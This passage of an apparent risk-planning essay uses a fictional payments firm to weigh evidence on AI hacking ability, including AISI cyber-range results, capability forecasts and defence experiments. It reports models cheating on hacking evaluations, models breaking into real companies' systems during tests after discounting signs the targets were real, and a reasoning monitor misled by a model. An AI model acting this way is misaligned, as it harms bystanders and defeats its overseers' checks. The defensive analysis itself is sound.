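*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the broader argument for slow change. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting as an independent superhuman force. People have to build products, change how organisations work and satisfy regulators before a new ability has economic effects.

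Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

This doesn't apply directly to hacking. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for slow organisational adoption. Their case about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society can absorb attacks. Hughes and colleagues' findings suggest that gangs have some organisational limits too, but a gang doesn't need a regulator's approval or a maintenance night.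 If organisational change is slow, Marlbeck may adopt better defences only after its attackers have adopted better tools.

This is partly why Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that society can rely on keeping them from bad actors. Resilience spreads defences across many organisations instead of relying on restricted access as a single barrier.

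Estonia, which has faced sustained attacks since 2007, offers a more detailed example. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a doctrine that aims to make incidents "non-decisive" rather than impossible. The first step is to choose the services that must not fail, much as a company chooses its crown jewels. The doctrine also calls for quick, honest public statements, because an attacker may be trying to make a government look helpless. It still treats the threat as serious, since Raieste and colleagues think AI has already made attacks cheaper and more numerous.

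A measure that benefits society may not suit Marlbeck, however. If every shop had a second payments processor ready, an attack on Marlbeck would do much less damage to the public, but Marlbeck's customers could also leave more easily.

### Keeping money on ordinary losses

On this view, Marlbeck should not cut its work on fraud, ransomware and staff mistakes to fund protection against an imagined attacker. HSF Kramer similarly tells clients not to neglect security programmes already under way or let hype distract them from the basics.

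Suppose Marlbeck's fraud team costs £400,000 a year and prevents £1.2m of losses. Closing it would cover the running costs of the new protections, but the company would lose another £1.2m a year to fraud. In the assisted case, the expected loss from attacks on the ledger was also £1.2m a year, so the new protections would have to prevent all of it to break even. In the autonomous case, the expected loss was £18m, so preventing 7% of it would be enough.

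The finance director's argument is therefore strong if the assisted case is right, and much weaker otherwise. Even in the autonomous case, closing the fraud team would be a poor way to raise the money if Marlbeck could delay an office move instead. Some of the new protections also reduce ordinary losses. Offline backups help after ransomware or an administrator's mistake, and a second approver may catch a dishonest colleague.

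### If attackers adopt quickly

The main reply is that slow adoption may not last. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) calls limited uptake "an unstable equilibrium". Once automation cuts costs enough, attackers tend to adopt it quickly, even if it often fails. Early phishing kits were unreliable but still made money because their users could try so many victims. Automating only the search for flaws could be enough to make more targets worth attacking.

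In the finance director's table, a rise in adoption from 10% to 80% would increase successes from 0.1 to 0.8 a year. If the same model also got past Marlbeck's response 80% of the time, there would be 3.2 successes a year. A cheap and capable model could plausibly raise both rates at once, so it is unsafe to assume that the other conditions will limit the effect of capability.

Even people who distrust AI companies' publicity take the risk seriously. Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, suggests that withholding Mythos suited Anthropic commercially, since the model was expensive to run and hints of its power could raise the company's value. He still expects attackers to use such models to find and automatically exploit flaws in all kinds of systems. He also notes that another company reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. The Cloud Security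 Alliance adds that many protections work only by making an attack slow and tedious, which hinders a machine less.

The claim that criminals are slow to adopt AI is now the weakest part of the case. The forum evidence ends in 2025, and the NCSC has since reported a marked rise in attacks that use AI agents. Stolen money should remain difficult to launder for longer, although this protects Marlbeck only from thieves. Good backups and a practised response reduce the harm however many gangs have the model, so the argument for resilience does not depend on slow adoption.

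The distinction between capability and risk also still holds, so Marlbeck can watch more than test scores. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, the criminologist Benoît Dupont suggests tracking how often sellers on criminal markets advertise AI features. Sellers exaggerate, and many of the products only resell access to ordinary chatbots, so a rise in advertisements would be weak evidence by itself. Steady sales of a tool that attacks payment companies would be much stronger evidence, and a reason for the finance director to reconsider the 10%. A state preparing to attack Marlbeck would not advertise, so an absence of such sales would not show that the risk of a state attack is low.

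## Can anyone predict how capable the model will be?

Marlbeck's assessor guessed that a model in the extreme case would succeed in 40% of its attempts, and the finance director guessed that 10% of gangs would adopt such a model. Planners disagree about whether anyone can do better than guess. Those who calculate expected losses have to estimate the model's capability, because the loss depends on how often attacks succeed, while planners who start from consequences are supposed to avoid the problem by assuming that the attacker gets in.

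Marlbeck can rank its most critical assets without a forecast, but it needs one to decide when to act. If the new signing module takes nine months to buy and install, directors who expect a dangerous model in three years can order it next year, while directors who expect one in six months are already late. Forecasts therefore need to be good enough to set dates like these.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government and has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. Its results show how well trends in that ability have held up.

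### Measuring ability by the length of a task

The tasks in AISI's basic test suite are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI gives each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then works out a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

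AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date to estimate how long the time horizon takes to double. Its estimate was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, in February 2026. Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, did far better than either estimate implied. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

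Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found that AI models' hacking ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The last column below shows what each rate would mean if it continued for a year.

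| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

This is good evidence that ability is growing quickly. The trend also doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out any one pre-Mythos model only moves AISI's February estimate of the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But modest differences in the rate matter a lot over the life of a plan. In two years, a one-hour time horizon would grow to eight hours at AISI's November rate and to more than 34 hours at its February rate.

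The suite is also running out of difficult tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI can calculate a time horizon only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the models succeed too often. The limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve, so the doubling time depends partly on the limit the tester chooses.

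AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that passes a task by cheating may lack the skill the task was meant to measure.

### The Last Ones

A real attack requires many such tasks in the right order, so AISI also uses cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI deliberately built weaknesses into the network, and nobody defends it.

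In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI then tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten. That version was also the first model to complete another range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

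The improvement in Mythos Preview came from a later version of the same model, so an organisation that watches only for new model names could miss it. Better supporting software can also improve results without a new model, and a forecast based on release dates would miss that too. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consultancy tested the models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work, then closed the gap between the models.

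### How far behind open-weight models are

Marlbeck is more likely to face an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, than the best model in a developer's laboratory. How long Marlbeck has to prepare therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how many months open-weight models trail closed ones by finding an older closed model with similar results and comparing release dates. On 70 of AISI's basic tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the ranges, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six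 to ten months behind.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, it cost $1.19, but that model got less far. In November, the NCSC partly blamed "cheap, capable open models" for the falling cost of AI-assisted attacks, as Martin reported.

If the delay stays the same, Marlbeck can use it to set a deadline. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The NCSC also expects comparable open models during 2027.

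However, AISI measured the delay against closed models released no later than February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their jump in capability. It warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. They might need longer than seven months, or a developer might find a shortcut. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, still trailed the leading closed US models when AISI and its American counterpart tested it. Marlbeck should plan for the short end of the range, because being ready two months early has little downside.

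### The Zero Energy test

By the summer, The Last Ones was no longer hard for the best models, and AISI had begun building more difficult ranges in consultation with the NCSC. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range is meant to test whether a model can find its own way through a network with no deliberately planted route.

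AISI's cyber range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review the security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated software protects the machines. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no other guidance.

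| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI did not time human attackers. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the network, which is a different job from breaking into it.

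Both Astra models did original security research during the test, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

AISI attached many caveats. Several of them suggest that a real attack would be harder than the test:

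- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions.
- No security team was watching or responding.
- Because of a setup error, the models could reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep closed to them at first. They had no login details, but in effect they began as an intruder who already had a foothold.
- One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September onwards.

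The models may be able to do more than the test showed. They had no internet access or human help, and better supporting software or a larger budget might have improved their results. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The size of the test network, Zero Energy, could have made the task harder or easier. It is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search.

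The NCSC says the results are not proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", KBY Technologies reports. But the runs give strong evidence about this one network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which would happen only about one time in 20 if its true success rate there were 78%, so the rate is probably higher than that.

### What the jump does to forecasts

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At AISI's February rate, a time horizon grows by about 80% in four months. A forecaster could not have predicted from that figure that Sol would fail every attempt at Zero Energy and that its successors would succeed in every completed run.

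A model can improve steadily at the individual steps of an attack while its success rate on the whole attack stays near zero and then rises sharply. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and the model must get each one right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the attack about once in 800 attempts. At 99% per step, it completes the attack 74% of the time, and at 99.9%, 97% of the time. This is a simplification, because real models can retry a failed step.

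Separate tests of the same models fit this explanation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on short exercises in attacking networks, compared with 94% for Sol. On finding and exploiting flaws, it averaged 100% to Sol's 85%. These gains are modest compared with the difference on one range, where GPT-6 Astra won every completed run and Sol won none.

Results on an easier range did not give much warning either. Sol had the best score on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, when AISI compared it with other models in the summer, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Sol failed at Zero Energy, and a planner who reasonably concluded from this that hardened networks were safe for some time would have been wrong within months.

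This makes Marlbeck's expected loss very unstable. The assessor's £18m for the autonomous case assumed that 10% of attempts succeed. If she had used Sol's record on Zero Energy instead, the figure would have been close to zero, and with a 78% success rate it would have been £140m. Neither figure would be right for Marlbeck, which has an engineer on call and a different network, but a method whose result can change this much between two models is a poor basis for a five-year budget.

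Forecasters can fairly reply that the trend got the direction right. A planner who assumed in February that ability would keep growing sixfold a year was better prepared than one who assumed it would stay level. Most of the known errors have also been underestimates. AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and sees no sign that progress is slowing, and GovAI's forecasts now look too slow as well. Marlbeck can therefore use a trend as a warning that a capability may arrive earlier than forecast, although past underestimates don't guarantee that the next error will be in the same direction.

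The way AISI ran the test may also explain part of the jump. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. If so, the models' abilities were closer than their results, and hardened networks were at risk earlier than people thought.

### What a saturated test cannot measure

When a model passes every time, testers call the test saturated. AISI can no longer use Zero Energy's success rate to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with a stronger model, since both would score 100%. It also cannot tell how much harder a network would have to be to stop either model. AISI says it cannot put a precise number on how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

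Time and cost can still show improvement after models reach a perfect success rate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect records in AISI's tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed only about 40% of the money and 36% of the time. Marlbeck can use these figures to see how cheap this kind of attack is becoming, but not to judge whether a model could manage a more difficult one.

Tests that models still fail are more informative. In Irregular's exercises on evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, so this skill had barely changed while scores for others reached 100%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This finding and AISI's result can both be true, because the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. A company that read only one of the two reports could greatly overestimate or underestimate the risk.

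### Using the results without a forecast

Marlbeck, an example with invented details, can learn from the last test without predicting the next model. In that test, a model took over a network called Zero Energy. The network and the model are both described and the cost of the takeover is known, so Marlbeck's assessor can compare Zero Energy with her own network.

| Feature | Zero Energy | Marlbeck |
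|---|---|---|
| Dedicated workstation for administrators | Yes | No, they use their ordinary laptops |
| Signed or encrypted internal traffic | Yes | On the ledger only |
| Automated protection on machines | Yes | Yes |
| Old, unsupported systems | None | The server that sends files to two small banks |
| Cloud systems | None | The payment gateway |
| People who respond to alarms | None | An engineer, after about 40 minutes at night |

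In the first four rows, Marlbeck is no stronger than the compromised network. The assessor can conclude that an intruder with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra and a foothold inside would probably take over Marlbeck's network if nobody intervened. This judgement is about an existing model, so it would hold even if AI progress stopped. It also justifies some of the work, such as giving administrators a separate workstation and replacing the old server.

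The comparison is of little use for assessing the payment gateway, because Zero Energy had no cloud systems. It also does not show how likely an outsider is to get the first foothold. AISI plans to separate these questions in the next version of the range by testing one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

### Events that trigger a new assessment

An annual review is too slow when models can go from failure to complete success between two reviews. Marlbeck can instead list the events that would change its assessment and decide in advance how it will respond to each. These events should be test results or changes in who has a model, not product launches. OpenAI released all three of the models in AISI's test within about four months, and a team that rewrote its assessment after every launch would have little time for other work.

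| Event | Action at Marlbeck | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A model beats a harder range | Compare the range's protections with Marlbeck's, and stop relying on any that failed | 1 week |
| A developer declares its top hacking threshold crossed, or cannot rule it out | Score the crown jewels again under all three cases, and set a four-month deadline for unfinished work | 2 weeks |
| New supporting software makes existing models much better at hacking | Treat it as a new model and repeat the comparison | 2 weeks |
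| An open-weight model matches a closed model that beat a hardened range | Rate the attack on the ledger and backups Very High, close all non-essential remote access, and put an engineer on site at night | 2 days |
| Someone steals the weights of such a model | Take the same steps, and check that the offline backups restore correctly | 1 day |
| A model beats a range with active defenders | Stop counting on night monitoring to save the ledger, and turn on automatic isolation | 2 days |

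The open-weight event leads to the largest change because it alters who can attack. Marlbeck could not tell beforehand whether a powerful model would reach many criminals, but would know once the weights were published.

The developer may give the earliest warning. Nearly four months before AISI published its Zero Energy results, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had rated Sol only High, so its ratings matched the range results well. But this is only one case, and developers that rate their own models have commercial reasons both to play down the models' dangers and to advertise their power.

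Trigger events work only if somebody makes them public. A state that built a capable model in secret would set off none of them, and public tests can lag behind releases. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November but published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. Marlbeck should therefore also keep a fixed quarterly review.

The other weakness is that some work takes longer than the warning period. Marlbeck's signing module takes nine months to buy and install. If Marlbeck waited to order it until a closed model beat a hardened range, the module would be ready two to five months after an open-weight equivalent was due. If it waited for the open-weight release, the module would be nine months late. Marlbeck should therefore start the slow work now and use the triggers only for measures it can take within days, such as closing remote access.

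### What would settle the question

Forecasters could show how accurate their predictions are by publishing them before each test. De Zoete's remark shows that AISI expected Zero Energy to last longer, but it gives no date or probability, so nobody can tell how large the error was. Before the next range opens, AISI and outside forecasters could each record their estimate of the chance that a given model will beat it.

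The Brier score is a simple way to mark such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Someone who gave GPT-6.2 Astra a 10% chance of beating Zero Energy would score 0.81, and someone who said 70% would score 0.09. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25. If forecasters did clearly better than that over about 20 tests, and better than a plain extension of the trend, Marlbeck would have reason to use their numbers in its budget. Twenty tests could take years, since each range takes months to build. Forecasts of cost and time would give results sooner, because every successful run supplies a figure to check.

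AISI could also rerun Sol on Zero Energy with a much larger budget. If Sol succeeded in some runs, the change from Sol to Astra would look more like steady progress that a low budget had hidden, and forecasters would know to track the budget needed for success as well as the success rate. If Sol still failed every time, the case for a real jump would be stronger.

Ranges with active defenders would help most with the extreme case, which no published range result has tested. AISI plans to add active defences, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends the same because tests on passive systems are close to saturation. If one model beat a defended range in 5% of runs, the next in 20% and a third in 45%, forecasters would have a gradual trend that Marlbeck could use to set dates. If success again jumped from no runs to all runs between two models, planning without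 a forecast would be safer.

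## Do ordinary defences still work?

Marlbeck has to decide what to buy before better tests are available. Much of its plan consists of ordinary measures, such as second login checks, a divided network and someone to answer alarms. Specialists disagree about whether these would work against a very capable model.

The national agencies expect good basic security to stop or limit most attacks. AISI held that view even after AI agents in one of its own tests targeted real people. Its *Incident Report* calls standard cyber hygiene the most effective response and argues that it matters more as AI advances.

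Others think an extreme model would find a way through any connected system. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cyber security at the consultancy Accenture, thinks only an air gap, meaning complete physical separation, can now contain such models (quoted in Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). He was talking about laboratories that test AI, but the same reasoning applies to companies, because a model that keeps looking for weaknesses will probably find one. Marlbeck can't use an air gap because it processes payments and has to be connected to shops and banks.

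### What recent attacks relied on

GAO found in its November 2026 report that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional attacks. It drew on published evidence, interviews with specialists and a meeting of experts held over several days. The low-skilled attacker of February 2026 used stolen passwords to get into devices that lacked multi-factor authentication (a second login check). That check would probably have kept the attacker out of most of the devices, however good the AI was.

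GAO's description of a malware laboratory from June is less reassuring. The laboratory's AI agents looked for new techniques in security research, tried them in test environments and reported the results. An attacker who has tested techniques against the security product Marlbeck uses may already know how to avoid setting off its alarms.

State-linked groups use AI agents too. In November 2025, Anthropic identified a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026). In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee describes the operation as largely autonomous and argues that current defences were not built for it.

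By September 2026, Google's threat researchers were reporting that a range of state-linked and criminal groups had built AI into their attacks (Jones, 2026, *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI*). *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has also documented the first known zero-day exploit that attackers developed with AI.

Most of this record supports the agencies. But attackers tend to take the easiest way in, so a break-in through a missing login check doesn't show that the check would have stopped the attacker. Several accidents in 2026 give better evidence, because some of the models involved met stronger barriers than others.

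### When developers' models entered real companies

In 2026, models from four developers broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems in July. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) the same month, after checking 141,006 test runs, and later disclosed a fourth incident. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports one intrusion by a Meta model, and Willison (2026) notes on his blog that Google has confirmed three by Gemini, all in May. A test by AISI led to attempted attacks on outsiders but, as far as AISI can tell, no real harm.

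The table covers the cases with enough detail to show what noticed or stopped the activity.

| Test | Who was affected | What noticed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, several models | Hugging Face, and four accounts on four other services | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring and its security staff |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties that Anthropic has not named | Anthropic found it in August, about seven months later |
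| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the test's fictional target | Anthropic's review in July |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious software package, one of them at a security company | The public package registry removed the package after about an hour |
| Anthropic, a research model | One company, found while scanning about 9,000 targets | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
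| AISI, mainly Claude Mythos 5 | An open-source software project and people connected with it | A maintainer refused the code, and AISI's network monitoring raised an alarm |

The intrusion at Hugging Face is the strongest evidence that ordinary defences no longer work. OpenAI (2026) says its models used stolen credentials and zero-days, so faster patching alone would not have kept them out. But Hugging Face's defences still limited the damage. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder moved through several internal clusters over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign that the intruder had altered public models or published software.

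The models used one of the four other accounts to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. The affected parties included a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, although Fortune (2026) notes that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised.

An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. Hugging Face has since improved its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Marlbeck's night engineer takes about 40 minutes to act, and she needs written authority to disconnect a system without first finding a director.

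The cases in Anthropic's July report fit the agencies' view better. The models mostly got in by basic means, such as weak passwords and pages that required no login, and found no complex flaws. Yet the two companies that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed the intrusions, even though one model had taken credentials and several hundred rows of data from a live database. A company that neglects basic defences may also lack the monitoring to detect an intrusion.

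Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. In September it took the harsher view that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and recklessly pursued their task. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. Other companies therefore can't count on a stray model to stop itself.

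Organisations also cannot count on the developer to notice such incidents. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught them. Its live blocking tools reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

Marlbeck could have been any of these bystanders. It might share a name with a fictional company, install a public software package, or turn up in a scan of thousands of addresses. Good basic security helps most against the scan, because a model looking for any system it can break into will probably find an easier one first. It helps less if the model has chosen Marlbeck as its target.

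Marlbeck can make two inexpensive preparations based on these cases. Anthropic had trouble contacting one of the companies, so Marlbeck should publish a security address that someone reads every day. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI services, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Marlbeck, or the outside firm it would call, should have such a model ready before an incident.

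### Experiments with active defenders

Researchers have to run the same attack with and without better defences to learn what difference they make, because accidents don't show what would have happened otherwise. Few have done so. In the most detailed published comparison, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set an AI attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, against several simulated networks, first without an AI defender and then with one. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one, alias2-mini. On the company network and the network of two linked organisations, the defender also had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords.

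| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one hour | 6 of 6 targets taken | None | None |
| 30 machines, one hour | 20 of 30 targets taken | None | None |
| Company network | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min | 11 machines in 4 h 45 min |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines in about 48 h | None in 6 h 53 min | None in 4 h 39 min |

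The first two rows show the best defensive arrangements, in which the defender could protect every machine. When the defender protected only one machine, the attacker still took four of the six targets on the small network and 18 to 21 of the 30 on the larger one.

The zeros are weaker evidence for the defences than they look. On the 30-machine network, the defenders succeeded by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. At Marlbeck, that would stop payments, just as an attack would. On the network of two organisations, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions when there were no defenders, and took only three machines in the first four hours. A defended run of less than seven hours is therefore too short to show that the network would have held.

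The company network is a better guide for Marlbeck. The stronger defender tripled the time the attacker needed and nearly halved the number of machines lost, but the attacker still gained control of the central login system. This defender had replaced the staff passwords but left factory passwords on its own monitoring tools. The weaker defender spotted the attacker much sooner but then locked itself out of its own machine and saved nothing.

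Balassone and colleagues repeated the contest on the company network and the network of two organisations, ten times each, with the attacker imitating five known state-linked groups:

- On the company network, the attacker won all ten runs. It took 4.6 machines on average against the stronger defender and 9.8 against the weaker one.
- On the network of two organisations, the defenders held or drew all ten. In one of these runs, the attacker took two machines after the defender had stopped work.
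- Across both networks, detection took between eight minutes and more than two hours, and in three runs the defender never detected the attacker.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout alone determined the outcome. The company network let an intruder move around easily, while the other was divided into separate parts. This supports the agencies' advice to divide networks, but the company network also used factory-set and reused passwords. According to the earlier study, strong passwords partly explain the other network's success. Two networks are too few to show which difference mattered more. Ten failures in ten attempts are also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

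Both studies come mainly from Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, although that model often did badly. The attacking model they used dates from February 2026, is much weaker than the Astra models, and did little to hide its activity. The results show that a defender can slow a capable model down, but they do not test the extreme case, because the compromised network was badly secured.

Tests with people are even rarer. In a live contest in the spring, ten teams of eight students and one team made up only of Anthropic's AI agents, with up to 32 working at a time, defended against human attackers. The AI team came seventh of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Because the attackers were human, the contest compares defenders with one another but doesn't show how well human defenders would do against an AI attacker.

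AI defenders are also poor at cleaning up after an attack. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models the disks of ten compromised cloud machines and the alerts from a security product. The models reliably found the problems flagged by the alerts, but often missed intrusions that had triggered none. No model fully identified and repaired the damage on any machine. Marlbeck should therefore rebuild compromised machines from clean copies rather than rely on an AI agent to remove the intruder.

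AISI used a copy of its own cloud platform, including its alarms, to test whether they would detect an AI agent. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alarm system flagged nothing the agent did. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines themselves, flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. Marlbeck could run the same exercise to find out whether its own alarms would flag an agent.

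One result suggests that a newer model can beat a defended network. Only Claude Mythos completed the network in Booz Allen's test. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes that network as defended, with sensors recording each intrusion. But recording an intruder is different from removing one, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would fare against a team that responds.

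Decoys, such as fake passwords that raise an alarm when used, have even less evidence behind them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* let its AI defender set up decoy services but did not compare runs with and without them.

This gap matters because the autonomous and extreme cases differ only in whether the model faces defenders who respond. AISI's usual ranges, including Zero Energy, have had no such defenders. AISI acknowledged in April that the ranges also don't penalise models for setting off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. A model gains nothing by avoiding detection in such a test, so its success may overstate what it could do against a monitored network. It may equally be good at avoiding detection in ways the test doesn't reveal. GAO and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026)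 both report that there is no widely accepted way to measure these abilities, so Marlbeck can't easily compare one supplier's claims with another's.

### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can also use AI before an attack. The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used frontier models to search their published code for flaws. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. Some could have let attackers get past a login, see private data or run their own code on government systems.

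The organisations fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. They also patched high-risk flaws that they judged exploitable, and other protections already covered some of the rest. The centre does not say how many lesser findings remain open. It also gives no figure for staff time, which may have cost more than the models because people had to check the models' findings.

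AISI had the same experience with its cloud platform. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most alarming reports, but it took the most human time because experienced engineers had to weed out the false and exaggerated ones. Letting an agent attack the platform was more productive. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150, and AISI closed it.

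The nine organisations averaged 45 findings each. If Marlbeck had as many, checking them at half a day each would take an engineer about 23 days, which is manageable. Marlbeck could not scan the payment software itself because the supplier holds the code, so it should ask the supplier to do it. The government trial shows that AI can find real flaws cheaply. It does not show that fewer attacks succeeded afterwards, and a stronger model might find flaws that these models missed.

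### Sorting the defences

Together, the attacks, accidents and experiments support some of Marlbeck's defences much better than others.

| Effect | Defences | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping entry | Strong passwords, second login checks, no exposed pages, human review of outside code | Good against simple attacks. The Hugging Face case shows that zero-days and stolen credentials can defeat a company's outer defences |
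| Limiting spread | A divided network, replacing passwords, monitoring with someone who responds | Promising, from one real case and two related sets of experiments with an older model |
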